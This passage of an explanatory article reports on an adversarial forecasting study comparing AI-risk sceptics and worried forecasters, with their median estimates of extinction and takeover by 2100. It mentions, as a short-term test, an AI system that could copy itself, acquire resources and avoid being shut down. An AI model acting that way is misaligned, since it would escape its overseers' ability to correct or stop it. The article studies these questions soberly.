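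They spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years.

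| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

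Two months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the worried participants and the sceptics. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three did so because politicians had begun to take AI seriously, not because a sceptic had persuaded them. Each group could describe the other's reasoning well, so they can't have disagreed mainly because they hadn't had time to absorb the arguments. Scott Alexander had suggested that many participants in an earlier tournament, in 2022, lacked that time.

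The forecasters largely agreed on whether powerful AI was coming, as the table shows, and they expected fairly similar things in the next few years. One of the best short-term tests they found was whether, by 2030, an independent evaluator would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

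The two groups differed more deeply in which reference class they chose. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so the sudden end of humanity is very unlikely, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. In a rare case of historical evidence changing someone's mind, one worried participant lowered a forecast after learning more about how often the arrival of humans had led to extinction.

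Sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that people who expect a break with the past need longer arguments because they have to explain why it would happen, while sceptics can simply point out that nothing like it ever has. Another reader replied that this may be true, but long arguments about the future are still usually wrong.

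The arithmetic supports that reply up to a point. If an argument needs five independent steps and each is 80% likely, all five will hold only about a third of the time, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. But the worried participants' own summary was that many things had to go right for humanity to survive, so either side can make the other's conclusion look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

The study had only twenty-two participants. The institute chose them because they disagreed, so the gap between them does not show how experts in general are divided. Open Philanthropy, which also funds much of the work on AI risk, funded the study, and its staff suggested many of the worried participants. Still, *Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by analysing arguments about AI from a popular podcast. It found that the two sides differ mainly in their forecasts and in how they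 think AI works, and much less in their moral values.

Later events have not clearly favored either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 forecasts from the 2022 tournament that had come due by mid-2025. These covered climate, nuclear weapons, disease and AI, and superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had expected in 2035 and experts in 2030.

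That is a reason to discount the sceptics' predictions of when AI will gain new abilities. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the two groups already agreed that very capable AI was likely this century. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most research on forecasting covers questions that resolve within two years, and that nobody knows how much skill forecasters still have when predicting eighty years ahead.

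The two groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would do severe harm in the next thousand years, with outcomes that included a halving of the population or widespread misery. Sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%. Several sceptics also denied being unconcerned. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.
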